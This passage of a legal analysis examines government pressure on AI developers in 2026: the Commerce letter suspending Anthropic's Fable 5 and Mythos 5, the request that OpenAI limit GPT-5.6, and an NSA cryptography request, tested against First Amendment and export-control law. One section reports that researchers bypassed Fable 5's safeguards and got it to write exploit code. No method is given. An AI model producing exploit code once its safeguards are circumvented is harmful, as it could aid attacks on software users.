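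In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor, Silverstein, notices objecting to certain books, and the distributor had complied. The state argued that Silverstein could have ignored the notices. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because people don't lightly disregard thinly veiled threats of prosecution. It held that the scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, even though the commission had no formal power to punish anyone. The Court also let the publishers bring the case, although the notices had gone to the distributor rather than to them.

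The modern test comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated banks and insurers in New York, and her department was investigating insurance policies that the NRA endorsed. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. She also published letters urging companies to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the NRA.

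The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's lawsuit go ahead. Officials may criticize and persuade, but they may not threaten a company with government action in order to punish or suppress someone's speech. To tell a threat from persuasion, the Court considered four factors: the official's words and tone, whether the official had regulatory authority over the listener, whether the listener understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. No single factor decides the matter, so even a polite letter may be coercive if the agency that sent it can close the business.

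Vullo was free to enforce New York's insurance law. The alleged violation was her offer of leniency in return for cutting off a group whose views she opposed. This limits how much the case helps Tamarack. An official who threatens to enforce a valid law for its ordinary purpose doesn't violate *Vullo*, so the company would have to show that the official was using the threat to suppress speech. That again raises the question of whether a model's output is speech.

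### Who can sue

A month after *Vullo*, the Court made such cases harder for third parties to bring. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake in a dispute needed to sue, so it didn't decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had often done so before officials contacted them. The users therefore couldn't trace a particular removal to a particular official, or show that officials were likely to cause more removals of their posts.

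A customer waiting for Tamarack's model would have less trouble with the first point, especially if the company announced that it was delaying the launch at the government's request. The second would be harder, because the model would probably be on sale by the time a judge heard the case, and the customer would have to show that officials were likely to delay the next one too. Tamarack itself would have standing, but it might not want to sue the people who will test its future models.

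### Conditions on contracts and licenses

Officials can also offer benefits instead of making threats. Robert Sindermann taught at a public college in Texas on one-year contracts, and the college declined to renew his contract after he criticized its regents. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court held that even if he had no right to the job, the college couldn't refuse to rehire him because of what he said. More generally, government may not deny a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right.

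The government can still attach conditions that specify what its money can be used for. The line between permissible and impermissible conditions is hard to draw, but *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) offers some guidance. Congress had offered money for fighting HIV abroad only to groups with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down that condition because it went beyond how groups used the money and dictated what they had to profess as their own belief.

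If the NSA wants to buy Tamarack's model, it can insist on testing the copy it is buying. Its legal position would be much weaker if it made the contract conditional on Tamarack also delaying the public launch. Under *FAIR*, the case about military recruiters, a condition can't be unconstitutional if Congress could impose the same duty directly. So a contract or license that requires access to the model is fairly safe from constitutional challenge, but one that requires a delay is as doubtful as a law imposing that delay directly.

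### The letter that shut down two models

The White House made its first known objection in April. Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, for a total of roughly 120. An anonymous administration official said the White House opposed the plan, citing concerns about security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) notes that the two sides had only recently begun to repair relations after Anthropic refused to give the military unconditional use of its software. Neither article reports that the White House threatened Anthropic.

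On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. The US government and the British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had therefore already undergone voluntary testing when the government acted against it.

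On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that a specified export now needs a license. Commerce doesn't have to publish such a letter or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but that this one was unprecedented in breadth. Anthropic needed a license before it sent either of two models abroad or let any foreign national use them, including those in the United States and its own employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top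 AI models* (2026).

Lutnick's letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might end up with foreign military-intelligence services. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter didn't cover.

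The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the controls. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the administration imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic called it narrow and said it had exposed only minor flaws.

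Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that the bypass had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, but its results are specific, and the letter contained no evidence to the contrary. If they are right, the order removed a model for doing something that its unrestricted competitors could also do.

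### Partial relief and the return of Fable 5

Two weeks after the shutdown, in a letter on June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter didn't change the restrictions on Fable 5. Lutnick also reserved the right to alter the list "at any time," as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

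According to Anthropic, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. News Anyway had wrongly reported in June that Anthropic had already restored it with nationality checks. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Remains Suspended* (2026) withdrew an earlier, similar claim on June 22 because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended.

In the June 30 letter, Commerce reserved the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments," according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for current and future releases. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer that sued over the controls, objects that the letter includes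 no criteria for reinstating the requirement and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic says its commitments build on earlier work with the government and include expanded early access to important new models for government testers. It describes the wider standard it hopes to develop as voluntary. But the company now knows what Commerce may do if it decides Anthropic has broken its promises. A court could see the June 30 terms as a voluntary settlement or as a condition on Anthropic's freedom to sell its product. The court's view might depend on the full text of the commitments, which neither side has published.

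### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

While Fable 5 was still offline, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported this request and called it the first to restrict an American model before its launch. A person familiar with the talks said officials were concerned about the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

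OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company knew it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI had originally planned no restrictions. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company was limiting access "at [the government's] request" and that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. In OpenAI's own tests on two web browsers, the strongest version of the model had found flaws but hadn't produced a complete working exploit by itself.

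CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced a general launch for July 9. Mitchell reports that a person familiar with the matter called this a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belong entirely to the companies.

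### The NSA's request about cryptography

In early December 2026, news organizations reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The request did not concern the release of models. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes somewhat milder terms, under which the companies would do such research only through small, defined teams that coordinated closely with the agency. A British official confirmed a new and valid discovery but saw no immediate danger.

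In a joint response on December 5, the companies said they had each found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, had promptly told the government, and were consulting officials about what to disclose. They didn't announce a pause. "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries," they wrote. Gulf News' *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws*, which quoted the statement, took it to mean that their research was continuing.

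The NSA has tried a similar approach with cryptography research. In 1981 a study group that included academic cryptographers recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication, and some did.

### Testing two requests against *Vullo*

*Vullo* isn't needed to show that the June 12 letter was coercive, because the letter was an order with penalties attached. It is less clear whether the GPT-5.6 and cryptography requests were coercive.

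By every published account, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which favors the government on tone, though Lutnick's reported interest in whether agencies had "approved" the model sounds less like a request. The two White House offices that asked have no licensing power, but the Commerce Department does. Lutnick, its secretary, spoke by phone with Altman less than two weeks after shutting down a competitor's model, Fable 5. No report describes an official mentioning consequences to OpenAI, but an official might not have needed to, since Fable 5 was still offline.

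The evidence of how OpenAI understood the request is mixed. The company accepted terms it disliked and hadn't expected, which suggests pressure. But it had been showing the model to officials since before the Fable 5 order, and it publicly described the limited release as the best route to a wider one. On this evidence, a coercion claim might well survive an early motion to dismiss. The plaintiff would then have to show that officials wanted to suppress speech. They appear to have been worried about hacking, and nothing reported suggests that they cared what GPT-5.6 would say about politics. If a court treated the delay as holding back protected output, *Bantam Books* would be the better precedent, because an informal licensing system can be a prior restraint without targeting a viewpoint.

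The NSA's request looks less coercive. The agency has no general power to regulate private research, and the reports mention no penalty. Above all, both companies publicly disagreed and apparently carried on, which companies that feel threatened don't usually do. The NSA does have some influence over them because its director decides which models count as covered under Executive Order 14409. If the agency hinted that it might treat a company's next model less favorably, the request could quickly start to look coercive.

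The speech claim, however, is much stronger here than in OpenAI's case. Mathematicians who write up a weakness in an encryption method are speaking in the ordinary sense, whether or not a model helped them find it. If the NSA's request were compulsory and also blocked publication, it would be close to the order against *The Progressive*, and the government would have to defend it with evidence about the particular discovery.

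### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Even an order that doesn't violate the First Amendment needs statutory authority. The Commerce Department's authority covers exports, and it is far from clear that Anthropic exports anything when a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question.

Commerce can most easily justify export controls on model weights, because anyone who has the weights has the technology itself, so sending them abroad looks like an export. But as Rozenshtein points out, a control on weights alone wouldn't affect ordinary customers, who never receive them. It would restrict foreign employees who work with the weights, possibly including the people best able to repair the safeguards.

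For foreigners inside the United States, the government has to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chat with Fable 5 releases neither, because the user sees only an answer. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release. Its rules also exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from object code to the source.

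The department has taken the same view of cloud services. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the customer receives no technology or source code, according to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq. The opinions are still on the department's website. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access. This suggests lawmakers thought it didn't already have that power. Courts usually give little weight to bills that haven't become law, but this one is consistent with the department's past position.

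Commerce has two plausible replies. The first is that access may reveal some of the technology after all, if a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, a process called distillation. But reverse engineering poses a similar risk with object code, which the rules exclude anyway. Rozenshtein suggests the second reply, that some *outputs* may be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop something already on the control list, such as software for cyberattacks. That could justify controlling exploits, but it fits the June 12 letter poorly, because the letter restricted whole models and identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

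The letter's scope was another problem. The regulation on military-intelligence users covers listed countries, including China and Russia, while the letter applied to everyone, including Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground.

Four House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Lieu, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process for controls on emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other available models could do the same things. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency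 review and that the law didn't require one.

### Whether Congress has to say so more clearly

A judge who thought the export rules could be read this broadly might still ask whether Congress intended that. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court is reluctant to find a power of vast economic and political importance in vague or rarely used statutory language. In 2021 it blocked a federal health agency's pandemic ban on evictions, which the agency had based on a 1944 law about measures such as fumigation. In February 2026 it held that a president's emergency power to "regulate" imports doesn't include tariffs, though only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

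The power to decide who may use the most capable AI models seems important enough for the doctrine to apply, since one company's model can have hundreds of millions of users. Congress wrote the export statute for goods and technical know-how, and nobody enforced it against access to a hosted model in its first eight years. The government would answer that the letter concerned two models for 18 days, and that some justices think the doctrine has little place in national security. Both arguments are reasonable, but the first gets weaker each time officials use the power.

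Commentators disagree about how courts would react. A Just Security article on the June executive order expects them to block any compulsory permit system that lacks a plausible statutory basis. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) advises caution about such predictions. In March, lawyers had predicted that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk would fail as soon as it was challenged in court, but it was still in force in June. The appeals court upheld the designation in September, which seems to support that advice.

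### Legion's suit and Anthropic's

Spencer Fane represented the customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for litigators. Legion had built its product partly on Fable 5, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside, and it planned to seek a preliminary injunction. Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (quoted in NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*) because a small company can't regain the ground it loses while its competitors keep working.

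Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute and that Fable 5 and its outputs fall under the sanctions law's exemption for informational materials. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that the government could do the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

*Murthy* would have been less of an obstacle for Legion than for most customers, since Anthropic had said publicly that it turned off the models because of the order. The export statute was a bigger obstacle because it rules out most suits against Commerce under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Legion might have had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. No judge decided either issue. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls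 in Law360* recounts that Legion dropped the case after access returned.

Anthropic didn't join Legion's suit. Its litigation concerns the supply chain designation, which it says was retaliation for speech. To win a retaliation claim, a company generally has to show that the government acted because of the company's speech and wouldn't have done so otherwise. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco thought Anthropic would probably succeed, because officials seemed to be punishing it for publicly criticizing their contracting demands. In September, judges in Washington ruled against Anthropic in a parallel case because they accepted that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term.

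That ruling would make it harder to attack the June 12 letter as retaliation. There is some evidence of retaliation. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. But Hegseth doesn't run the Commerce Department, the complaint about Fable 5 came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and officials restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later. OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order, which might reflect a grudge or Anthropic's alleged refusal to fix the problem.

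### Licensing in practice, and the government's best case

Critics from different political camps think voluntary review has become a licensing system. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had in effect created compulsory preapproval, and cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* took the same view of the unpublished August framework, as did Conner in October. If they are right, the government is running a licensing system that, as far as outsiders can tell, has none of the *Freedman* safeguards a statute would need.

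The government has a reasonable reply. Three days after a model with exceptional hacking ability was released to the public, officials learned that people could get around its safeguards. They say they asked the company to act and it refused. Writing a regulation would have taken months, and Congress had passed no law covering the situation. Commerce then relaxed the order as the facts changed, first for organizations that defend important systems and then for everyone. A spokesman told Semafor that the department had done this "in just two weeks," though relaxing the order for Fable 5 took a few days longer.

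The companies' consent is also evidence that they were not coerced. OpenAI chose a limited launch rather than fight the government, and it put its model on general sale within about two weeks. Anthropic has said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments. A court might therefore distinguish these dealings from a police officer's visit to a book wholesaler, and conclude that sophisticated companies were negotiating with officials over a danger that both sides took seriously.

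The emergency argument seems strongest for the first days after June 12, when nobody outside the company had fully checked the Amazon report. It weakens as time passes, particularly if older models could do the same things. Anthropic supported a blocking power on the condition that it came with a statutory process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, and it said this order was none of those things. OpenAI's consent is better evidence for the government, but OpenAI gave it while a competitor's model was under an order.

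### Why compliance leaves courts little to decide

Courts decide ongoing disputes, and a developer that complies usually ends the dispute before a judge can rule on it. OpenAI had nothing to sue over after July 9. Legion could have argued that its case wasn't moot, because the government can't always end a lawsuit by stopping the conduct being challenged, and Commerce had expressly reserved the right to repeat it. That argument might have worked, but Legion was a small company and would have been paying lawyers to get back a model it already had.

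Suing for damages afterward will rarely work. The Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people can't sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. State officials are easier to sue but often immune. Although the NRA won unanimously in the Supreme Court, the appeals court dismissed its claim against Vullo in 2025 because earlier cases hadn't made it clear enough that her conduct was unlawful. That leaves an injunction, which a judge will grant only to prevent harm that is continuing or likely to return.

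Developers also have good business reasons to give in. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks before the letter arrived, and investors dislike an open-ended fight with the government. If Tamarack refused the call on February 20, it could launch on March 1 and hope nothing happened. If it agreed and then sued, it might get a first hearing about when the extra month ended. Either way, it would need CAISI's testers, and perhaps Commerce's goodwill, for its next model in the fall.
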